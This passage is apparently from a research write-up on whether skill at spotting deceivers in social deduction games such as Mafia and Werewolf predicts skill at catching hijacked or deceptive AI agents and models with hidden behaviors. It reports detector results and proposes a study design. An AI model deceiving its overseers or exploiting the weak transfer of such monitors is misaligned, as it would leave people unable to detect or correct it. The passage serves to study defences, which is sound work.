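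The two honesty methods that Casey and colleagues tested did carry over from Among Us to Four Bridges. That is encouraging for preventing deception, but a method that changes the deceiver does not necessarily help anyone detect deception.

Results for hijacked agents give some reason for caution. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent logs, and none did better than chance on another, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of these designs reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the second collection, so the task could be learned. Without training on either collection, a general language model reached 0.930 when prompted to judge whether each action served a goal the user had not set.

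Werewolf transcripts differ more from agent logs than one set of agent logs does from another, so a detector trained only on game transcripts may fail completely on the logs. A capable general model may do well at both, but then we might learn little from its game score that we couldn't learn from an ordinary test of general ability.

Engels and colleagues' data could provide a first test, since largely the same models acted as overseers in all four tasks. The test would need to adjust for general ability, which tends to raise ratings in both Mafia and code review. It would then check whether models that detect deceivers in Mafia better than their general ability predicts also do better than predicted at reviewing code. With only 14 models, the correlation after this adjustment would have to be above about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance.

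A better study would test more models, each on two tasks. Each model would play the villager in Mini-Mafia against the same opponents every time, then audit a mixture of AuditBench models and models without hidden behaviors, without knowing how many of each there were. The researchers would score false accusations as well as successful detections, and would compare models of similar general ability.
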